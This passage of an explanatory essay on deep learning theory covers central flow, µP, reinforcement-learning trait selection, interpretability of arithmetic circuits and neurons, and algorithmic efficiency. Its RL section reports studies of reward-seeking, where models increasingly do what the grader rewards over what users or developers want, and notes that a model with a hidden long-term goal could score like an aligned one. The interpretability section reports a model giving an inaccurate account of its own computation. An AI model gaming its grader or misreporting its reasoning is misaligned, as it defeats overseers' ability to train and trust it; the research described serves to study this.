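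3. Average over several steps. The part proportional to x cancels out, because x is positive about as often as it is negative. The part with x² doesn't cancel, so it pushes the weights steadily toward lower sharpness.
4. Choose the average of x², written σ², that holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. Smaller oscillations would let the sharpness rise, which would make them grow, and larger ones would bring it down, which would make them shrink.

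The result is a smooth curve called the central flow:

dw/dt = −η · (∇L + ½σ²∇S)

In the two-weight example, y stays at 10 when 0.1σ² equals 0.02, so σ² is 0.2. While the sharpness is below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The central flow also explains how the loss can go up and down from step to step and still fall in the long run. The average loss is the loss on the smooth path plus σ²/η, the extra loss from bouncing between the walls of the valley. The loss on the smooth path falls steadily, but an ordinary loss curve shows only the total.

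Cohen and colleagues then applied the method to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Like Adam, it divides the learning rate by √v. If the resulting step is too large for the local curvature, the weights oscillate, the gradients grow, v rises, and the step shrinks. If the step is smaller than it needs to be, the oscillations fade, v falls, and the step grows. In a simplified version with a single v for all the weights, the effective learning rate settles near 2/S, the largest stable value, even though the optimizer doesn't compute the curvature. That value is 0.2 for a sharpness of 10 and 0.002 for a sharpness of 1,000. Other researchers had seen this behavior on simple bowl-shaped losses, and the central flow extends the result to neural networks.

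The analysis also shows that RMSProp drifts toward regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. The oscillations cause this drift, so an explanation of Adam based only on gradient sizes would not account for it.

Researchers already knew about the edge of stability, so the central flow explains it after the fact. But the equation also makes predictions that could fail. Given the starting weights, the data and the learning rate, it predicts the curve of the average loss, with σ² calculated from the equation instead of fitted to the run. Cohen and colleagues compared these curves with actual training for gradient descent and RMSProp on several kinds of network, and found close agreement over long runs. Gradient flow, the usual smooth approximation, departs from the actual training path once training reaches the edge. A corrected version from other researchers is slightly more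 accurate before the edge but also fails there. The derivation of the central flow is informal and proves nothing by itself, which makes these comparisons more important.

The main limitation is that the theory covers only full-batch training, while people train large models on small samples of the data. Similar oscillations occur with small samples, but nobody has derived a general central flow for that case. Existing calculations of SGD's average path cover only special conditions, such as a learning rate close to zero and a loss that is already near its minimum. The theory also assumes that sharpness rises, without explaining why. Calculating the central flow takes more computation than ordinary training because it requires the sharpness and its gradient along the way, so researchers can use it to understand a training run but not to save computation.

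### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

With Maximal Update Parameterization (µP), the theory came first. Engineers can try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but the best one is usually wrong for a large model, and repeating the search at full size costs too much. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings for larger models by working out what happens to a network as its layers become infinitely wide.

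Much of the idea depends on how sums grow. A unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the total grows only as √n. If every input is about 1 in size, starting weights of about 1/√n therefore keep the total near 1 at any width.

The changes made by training don't cancel in the same way, because the gradient moves the weights in directions whose effects on the total add up. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, so a single step can change the total by n · η. With a learning rate of 0.001, the change is 1 for a layer 1,000 units wide. For a layer 10,000 units wide it is 10, which would be much larger than the unit's previous total. Dividing the learning rate by 10 brings the change back to 1. µP therefore makes Adam's learning rate for hidden layers inversely proportional to their width,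 and has separate rules for the input and output layers.

µP's rule for the output layer shrinks the output enough that wide networks still learn new features of the data. With the older scaling, an infinitely wide network can fit its training data while its hidden layers hardly change. Theorists call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the hidden layers learn features. Simon and colleagues repeated a 2019 experiment that shows both in an ordinary small network, whose 200 hidden units are trained to reproduce the output of a network with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three target units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved.

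In 2022, Yang and a larger group tested whether the best settings carry over to larger models. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. They also tuned a model with 13 million weights and used its settings to beat the published results for BERT-large, which has 350 million. That search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

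This was a real prediction, because the rules existed before anyone trained the large models. The published results were a fairly weak baseline, though, since Wen's team later gained a lot by retuning the GPT-3 recipe. Beating an old recipe shows that the transferred settings are good, but a search at full size might still find better ones.

The same kind of calculation gives a different result for Muon. The singular values of Muon's step are all about 1, so the step can't stretch a list of inputs. With n inputs of size 1 and n outputs, each output changes by about the learning rate, whatever n is. The best learning rate should therefore stay the same as the model gets wider, which matches what Qiu and colleagues measured.

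The argument about sums covers the size of a step but not how, over a long run, the steps balance against weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Weight decay therefore needs the separate adjustment that Qiu and colleagues found.

The theory behind µP is also incomplete, because it lets a model's width grow while everything else stays fixed, and people who build larger models usually train them on more data too. Simon and colleagues think a full account of why settings transfer probably has to let width and data grow together. Engineers can use the rules without that account, but they can't be sure in advance how far the rules will hold.

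### Five lines of evidence for a general theory

Most of this work appears in an April 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues, who argue that a theory of deep learning is coming and call it learning mechanics. They point out that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training, so the difficulty is the system's complexity, not a lack of access to its parts. They want a theory that describes averages and totals, much as the gas laws describe pressure without following each molecule.

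They group the evidence under five headings. The examples below are theirs, but the last column applies a stricter test than they do.

| Line of evidence | Example | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that mathematicians can solve exactly | The order in which deep linear networks learn | Theory, for these simplified networks |
| Limits, such as infinite width | Lazy and rich training | Theory |
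| Simple empirical laws | Sharpness settling near 2/η | Observation |
| Rules for hyperparameters | µP; matching the learning rate to the batch size | Theory for µP, a rule of thumb for batch size |
| Behavior shared by many systems | Different models learning similar representations | Observation |

A deep linear network is a multilayer network without the nonlinear steps. The smallest example multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. Suppose a and b start equal, with a product of 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.01. Gradient descent gets halfway to the correct product in about 50 steps if that product is 10, and in about 350 if it is 1. The product stays near zero for most of those steps and then rises quickly. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under suitable starting conditions, a large linear network behaves like many such pairs side by side, one for each singular value of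 the task, and learns the strongest patterns first.

That agrees with one explanation of why Muon works, in which SGD learns common facts long before rare ones. It doesn't prove the explanation, because a linear network can't do most of what a language model does. Simon and colleagues value these models mainly as guides to what theorists should look for in real networks.

One result from linear networks led to predictions about other networks. With infinitely small steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² never changes. If a starts at 2 and b at 1, the difference stays at 3 throughout training. Theorists later traced this to a symmetry in the network, whose output stays the same when a is doubled and b is halved. They could then look for symmetries in other networks and predict which quantities training should conserve. Real training takes steps of finite size, so these quantities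 drift slightly, and the theory also describes that drift.

Engineers found the rule for batch size before theorists derived it. When they doubled both the batch size and the learning rate of SGD and took half as many steps, training followed nearly the same course. This works because, if the gradient hardly changes between two small steps, one step of twice the size using the average of the two gradients has nearly the same effect. Theorists later derived the rule from a model that treats SGD as a smooth path with random noise, and then argued that Adam's learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. A batch four times as large would need a learning rate four times as high with SGD but only twice as high with Adam.

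As the batch grows to include all the data, the noise disappears and the noise model becomes gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues showed that gradient flow describes training poorly at the edge of stability, so the noise model can't be right for every batch size and learning rate. The central flow covers only the noiseless case, which the noise model gets wrong, and nobody has yet combined the two.

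Simon and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Theorists have solved several nonlinear models, but each covers only part of what real networks do, and no common framework connects them. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. Scaling laws describe how loss falls with network size, data and computing power, but no theory can reliably predict the rate from the data and the network's design. Theorists can take the large-depth limit in at least two ways that lead to different solutions, and it isn't clear which matters more.

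They also admit that much of the field relies on an unproved assumption, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis. It treats a real network as an approximation of an infinitely large one, so finite size saves money but generally worsens performance. They say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that no other method could provide.

This evidence makes a good case that parts of deep learning follow mathematical laws, but a weaker one that those parts will join into one theory. Simon and colleagues set out to argue for the program, and some of them, including Cohen, did some of the work themselves. µP is probably more useful in practice than the rest of the list, because it gave engineers information they would otherwise have had to pay to find out.

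### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

Theorists have recently begun to ask what habits a model will pick up that nobody meant to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

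*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the problem with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. For a fixed set of possible answers it becomes

change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait / average fitness

An answer's fitness is the factor by which training multiplies its probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to have higher fitness than answers without it.

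The Qwen model from the random-reward experiments, for example, used code in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for answers without code. Suppose training kept only the correct answers, so that fitness is proportional to the reward. The covariance between code use and reward is 0.65 × 0.35 × (0.609 − 0.280), or 0.075. Dividing this by the average reward, 0.494, shows that the share of answers with code should rise by about 15 points, to 80%. Real training moves in smaller steps, but it also favors code, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

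*Trait Hitchhiking* tests the idea on an artificial model that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. A hidden quality score determined the rewards. The trait did not affect them, but the experimenters varied its correlation with quality. Training with GRPO made positively correlated traits more common and negatively correlated ones less common, and the sum of the equation's terms at each step closely tracked these changes.

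The equation explains well how a trait can spread, but it predicts little. If fitness means the actual change in an answer's probability, the equation is true by definition. It makes a prediction only when someone can calculate fitness beforehand, for instance from the rewards. Random rewards have zero covariance with code use on average, so they can't by themselves explain why Qwen came to use more code. The covariance also changes during training. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose and later fell, so the terms calculated at the start of that run would have predicted the wrong direction of change by the end.

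Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) is a more ambitious attempt. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, present a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. They want to find out which pressures encourage harmful traits, so that developers can change the training instead of correcting the traits afterward.

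The framework also makes a testable prediction. If training tasks become more varied while computing power stays the same, strategies that work on every task should gain on habits that work on only one kind. This is because a trick for one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, while working out what the grader rewards and doing it can be reinforced on every task. More varied training may therefore produce more reward-seeking, although developers often add variety to make models more generally capable.

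The idea is older than the framework. *Physics of RL*, online by March 2026, reached the same hypothesis with a toy model. Even when reward-seeking started out very rare, it prevailed if the training was varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability required the variety to grow by a roughly constant factor. Experimenters can look for the same straight line in real models, but the toy model can't be used to predict where it would fall.

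Relevant evidence from a real model also appeared before December. In July, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. Theories of selection can explain that result, but it was already known when the December framework appeared, and the study followed one run over time without changing how varied the tasks were. A direct test would train copies of one model on few or many kinds of task, using the same computing power for each, and then measure reward-seeking in each copy.

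Selection also doesn't fully determine a model's motivation. Redwood Research observes that a model that wants reward, one with a collection of useful habits, and one with some unrelated long-term goal could all score well. If they behave the same way in training, they get the same rewards, so selection can't favor one over another. Any prediction then depends on which motivation was more common initially or easier for the network to learn, both of which are much harder to measure than a score.

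A simple regularity may currently be more useful than any of these theories for forecasting the course of a training run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined how reinforcement learning changes a model's weight matrices, with tests on 13 models and 10 algorithms. Keeping only the component of each change with the largest singular value preserved over 99% of the gain in reasoning. That component also changed in a nearly straight line during training, so early checkpoints were enough to estimate where it would end up. Extrapolating this way made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

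That is a prediction with almost no theory behind it. An engineer can use it to estimate where the weights are heading, but not which behaviors those weights will produce. Without knowing the mechanism, the engineer also can't tell beforehand which training runs will stop following the line.

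## Inspection of trained models: the rules of thumb that networks learn

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a trained network produce its behavior. In O'Reilly's interview *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, Ameisen, who works in the field at the AI company Anthropic, compares it to biology. Researchers look for parts of a model that respond to certain inputs, then switch those parts off to see whether the behavior stops.

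Researchers inspect trained models to learn how the models produce their answers. Why a training method works is a separate question, although people say "nobody understands how AI works" about both. Someone could know every rule a language model uses to add two numbers and still not know why Muon lowers the loss faster than AdamW. Knowing the rules can help explain the training, but so far mostly in very small networks.

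### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic by combining many small rules of thumb, rather than by using a general method, like the column addition that children learn, or by recalling answers from their training data.

They studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the important components, they ran the model on one prompt but replaced a single component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer then shifted from 158 toward 38, the component was important. The important components were a few attention heads, which copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the middle and late feed-forward layers, which produce the answer. When they held every other component at its average output,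 the model kept 96% of its performance by their measure.

They then tested single neurons, the units inside the feed-forward layers. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

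No single rule gives the answer. Suppose this neuron works alongside two hypothetical ones, one that promotes results from 140 to 165 and another that promotes results ending in 8. Each rule leaves many candidates, but 158 is the only result that all three promote.

When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that matched a given pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other problems. In a stricter test, they used each problem's numbers and correct result to predict which rules should apply. Removing the neurons for those rules reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

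The account is less convincing about mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, which is evidence against the hypothesis that the model fails when too few rules apply. The combined push toward the correct answer was only slightly weaker for the failures.

Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that people chose the categories, and that Llama3-8B represents any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. It therefore doesn't receive the separate digits that column addition requires, and a model that processes one digit at a time might use another method. They suggest that better mathematical ability may need fundamental changes to training and architecture. This goes beyond their evidence, which covers only answers given in a single step. A model that writes out its working can carry digits in the text, whatever its neurons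 do at each step.

### An algorithm recovered in full

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found something much tidier in a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113.

The network adds by turning numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90, which points to 3. The network does this with 113 positions instead of 12:

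1. It represents each number n by the cosine and sine of the angle w · n, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency.
2. It combines the two numbers with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a matching one for the sine.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

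With a frequency of 1 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each using one frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. This explanation is much more complete than the one for Llama3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues could describe when a neuron responds and show that it matters, but they had no formulas that could replace the neurons.

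Other networks have learned the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network doing modular multiplication also adds, because multiplying two powers of the same number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so 2 × 6 equals 3⁵, which is 5. The network had first appeared to use every frequency, but only a few remained when the analysis ordered the numbers by exponent. Some bags of heuristics may likewise look disorderly only because researchers have not yet found the right way to analyze them.

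### What language models do when they add

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated its feed-forward layers with a larger set of more readable units, then mapped how those units influenced each other. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95.

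When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which didn't match the computation they had found. The model probably learned how to explain addition from text that people wrote, but learned to add in a different way. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of how it works.

The two paths fit the bag of heuristics fairly well. A rule about results between 150 and 180 estimates the size of the answer, and a rule about even numbers narrows down its last digit.

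Work in 2026 suggests that the mechanism is smaller and more general. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform base-10 addition. The model uses them for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups that respond periodically, each group with its own period, much like the frequencies in the modular addition network.

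This reuse is hard to reconcile with rules memorized for particular kinds of sum. But a neuron that responds to every tenth number fits both descriptions, because it applies a rule of thumb about last digits and also represents one frequency of a circular method. Nikankin and colleagues had already accepted that periodic features were part of the mechanism.

Shilov and colleagues, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B without choosing a task in advance. They found the most influential neurons for each prediction and grouped the neurons that often appeared together. They then tested the groups on new prompts. Removing a group had to change the prediction, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers had to preserve the prediction.

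One group of eight neurons passed both tests on a range of additions. Given a sentence about 43 cases, 40 of them at the border, the model predicted "three" as the next word, but it predicted "four" without those neurons. The rest of the network kept working during the tests, so the eight neurons can't be the whole mechanism.

Another group, of six neurons, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of these neurons does almost no harm, but removing several does harm, as with overlapping parts of a training recipe.

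### Does each neuron have one meaning?

These studies rely on neurons having readable roles, which many researchers doubted. Neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons could also respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

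On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the usual view of neurons with mixed meanings in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A standard example, from a 2020 paper Cammarata co-wrote, was a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to V shapes. According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* from Head Topics, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. A revision on October 30 clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

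Cammarata applied the same approach to language models. Hindustan Times gives the figures for GPT-2 XL, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives those for Qwen3-32B.

| Model | How researchers judged the neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | OpenAI project using GPT-4 | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Cammarata with newer AI tools, on 500 random neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
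| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Preliminary audit | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained |

In the Qwen figures, a neuron's positive and negative outputs ("poles") count separately. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and has promised a technical paper with more detail.

The 1.7% and 90% figures in the table measure different things, as thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything*, so they don't show a rise from one to the other. The 2023 project asked GPT-4 to describe each neuron, then scored the description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Having one main meaning is a looser requirement, because a description can be right about the main meaning and still miss much of what a neuron does.

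Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition work and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also objects that Cammarata's criterion is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a neuron that meets a much stricter standard. It responds strongly to the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and moves the output toward or away from blue when researchers change it. One of Cammarata's neurons responds to the letters "iy", to "diy", and to "do it yourself". It would not meet that standard, but Cammarata counts it as having one meaning that developed offshoots.

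Other research can support either reading. *NeuronScope* (2026) automatically splits single neurons into clusters of meaning, such as one for causes and another for prepositions. Cammarata might call these clusters offshoots. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that some apparent mixing has a simpler cause, since a neuron that responds to passages about both lenders and riversides may only be responding to the word "bank".

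When the criterion is loose, a clever enough observer can find a theme in almost anything. A good control would be to show the same judges both real neurons and random mixtures of neurons, unlabeled, and compare how often they found one main meaning in each. If they found one nearly as often in the mixtures, the 90% figure would be weak evidence that individual neurons have a main meaning.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared single units with random mixtures of them in 12 language models. They matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another and measured how well the pairs agreed on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 for real units and 0.25 for random mixtures, a small gap that appeared in every comparison between models. Real units also matched brain recordings and linguistic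 features better than random mixtures did, though the best mixtures did better still. So single units are not arbitrary, but they are not the best units of meaning. The results don't settle the dispute, because these units belong to the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, while Cammarata's claim is about neurons inside the layers.

Nanda also objects that knowing part of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a full understanding of the network, because neurons can do something unexpected in combination. This objection would stand even if Cammarata were right about most neurons. Shilov and colleagues' results give it some support. Their groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Their search method may account for some of the shortfall, and better tools could raise the figures. For now, researchers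 can say what many neurons respond to but can't explain most predictions.

### From a learned algorithm to a training recipe

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it throughout training. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, their network showed grokking, the delayed jump that also appeared in Wang's experiments with Muon.

They measured the loss in two altered versions of the network. One kept only the five key frequencies in its output, so its loss would fall as the circular method developed. The other lacked those frequencies, so its loss on the training examples would rise as the network stopped relying on memorized answers. The results divided training into three phases:

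| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Performance on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorizes the training examples | Poor |
| 1,400–9,400 | The circular method develops | Still poor |
| 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorized answers | Rises suddenly |

The jump came at the end of a long, gradual change that didn't show in the test scores. In this case, inspecting the trained network also helped explain why weight decay, one part of the training recipe, works. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorization does, so constantly shrinking the weights favors it. With less weight decay the jump came later, and without weight decay or a similar constraint it didn't come at all.

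*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) turned this into a predictive theory. Memorizing requires larger weights with every extra example, while the general method needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Memorizing should therefore require smaller weights than the general method when there are few enough examples. The theory predicted that a network that had already mastered the task would get worse at new examples if it continued training on a much smaller set, and experiments confirmed this. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) used the known algorithm to design networks that leave less room for memorization, in the expectation that they would skip the memorizing phase.

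Doing the same for a language model is much harder. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work on one tiny network, and their measures depend on knowing the final algorithm. Even then, they could not predict when the jump would happen.

Inspection of large models has more often shown where a change occurred than why. Yan and colleagues' work on the Qwen model indicated which layers were responsible for the gain from spurious rewards, but not why wrong rewards produced it. Nikankin and colleagues found that the arithmetic rules in Pythia-6.9B built up gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. But all the versions of the model they examined came from one training run, so comparing them can't show which part of the training recipe favored the rules.

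To explain Muon's advantage over AdamW in this way, researchers would have to train one model with each optimizer on the same data, find a computation that differs between the models, and show that the difference lowers the loss. They could reasonably start with how the models store rare facts. Test scores alone might not reveal such a difference, because two training recipes can teach a network the same task in different ways. For example, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training hyperparameters led networks to learn different mechanisms for modular addition.

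## Measurements across the whole field: where efficiency gains came from

Researchers can also measure overall progress first and then ask which methods produced it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the definition most researchers use, in which efficiency rises when better software reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If one recipe needs 10^21 arithmetic operations to reach a certain loss or benchmark score and a later recipe needs 10^20, efficiency has risen tenfold. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years.

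The total efficiency gain is whatever improvement remains after accounting for extra computing power, so it doesn't identify causes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more capital or labor. To identify the causes, researchers can measure known innovations separately and multiply the gains. Three changes that each halve the computing power needed should give a factor of 8. If the product falls far short of the total, some innovations are missing from the list or one of the measurements is wrong.

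### Predicting the loss

These comparisons depend on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. The best-known one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The "Chinchilla" fit, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, it gives

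L = 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58

With ten times as many weights and tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.162 + 0.281 = 2.13. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 · N · D operations, so that improvement requires 100 times as much computation.

Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024 and estimated the irreducible loss at 1.8. The difference matters more for large models. If the larger model's loss is 2.13, raising the estimate from 1.69 to 1.8 reduces the possible improvement from 0.44 to 0.33. The irreducible loss also depends on the text, and other researchers have found values from 1.68 to 2.01 for different collections of web pages.

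The Chinchilla fit corrected an earlier result. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan had concluded that most extra computing power should go into making models larger. Under their rule, 100 times as much computing power meant a model 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should both grow tenfold. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the 2020 models, the omission of some of their weights from the count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

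A scaling law can predict a model's performance without explaining it. Neither formula explains why its exponents have the values they do, so nobody can tell from the formula alone where it will stop working. The 2020 rule fitted the experiments it was based on but gave poor advice about larger models.

### What small ablations could account for

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of published language models to estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. They put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations had produced that gain.

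They started with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million weights. For each version, they measured how much computation it took to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the feed-forward layers | 1.17× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| Normalizing before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
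| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Best instead of worst learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

(SwiGLU is one of Shazeer's variants from 2020.)

Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM with the Transformer, gave a predicted total of 21.7×. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer directly with an LSTM, they measured a gain of only 7.9×. The one-at-a-time ablations probably overstated the gains because the parts of a recipe depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

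Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues used generous estimates from other papers. They allowed 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76×, which is 290 times too small to explain the overall efficiency gain.

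### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best result at each level of computing power, C. For a Transformer with an early recipe, and for an LSTM, the curves were:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 · C^−0.089

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^−0.067

The larger exponent means that the Transformer's loss falls faster as computing power grows. Solving the two equations for the same loss shows how much more an LSTM would need:

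| Operations for the Transformer | Loss above 1.9 | Operations for the LSTM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^17 | 2.30 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 29 |
| 10^19 | 1.53 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130 |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computing power roughly doubles its advantage over the LSTM. Someone who tested both at 10^16 operations and assumed a constant advantage would underestimate the Transformer's advantage at 10^22 by a factor of about 90. If the curves are extended to smaller scales, they cross at about 3 × 10^12 operations, and below that the LSTM would look better. A lab that tests ideas only on small models could therefore discard the most valuable ones.

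Switching from the 2020 scaling rule to the Chinchilla rule also helped more at larger scales. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the switch saves almost nothing at 10^19 operations, but makes training 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and about 7 times as efficient at 10^23. Most of the other changes they tested, including the switch from SGD to Adam, gave about the same gain at every size. By contrast, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank with size in the study by Wen's team.

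For 2023, they estimate a gain of 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that followed the 2020 rule, 3.7× from correcting the rule, and 2.6× from everything else they counted. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360×. They compare the gains by their logarithms because the gains multiply, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total. A factor of 6.5 remains between 3,360 and 22,000.

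That remaining gap may mean very little, because both totals are so uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate across about five powers of ten. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured losses at 10^16 operations, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. LSTMs might also scale better with more tuning, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that the 22,000 figure could be ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to use more computing power. The finding that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is better supported, and held in every version of their sensitivity test. However, they measured the difference in exponents without explaining it, and nobody yet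 knows why Transformers benefit more from extra computing power.

When gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress also depends on the older design used as the baseline. Suppose companies train the same mixture-of-experts design every year, each time with 4.1 times as much computing power as the year before, which is about how fast training budgets have grown. Its efficiency advantage rises by about 63% a year over an LSTM but stays at 2× over an ordinary Transformer. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore come from one old invention whose advantage grows with computing power.

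Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts companies' own figures much less, because they probably compare each recipe with one from a few months earlier. That seems right if they do, but Davidson is guessing how they measure and asks them to publish the data.

### Progress measured by benchmarks

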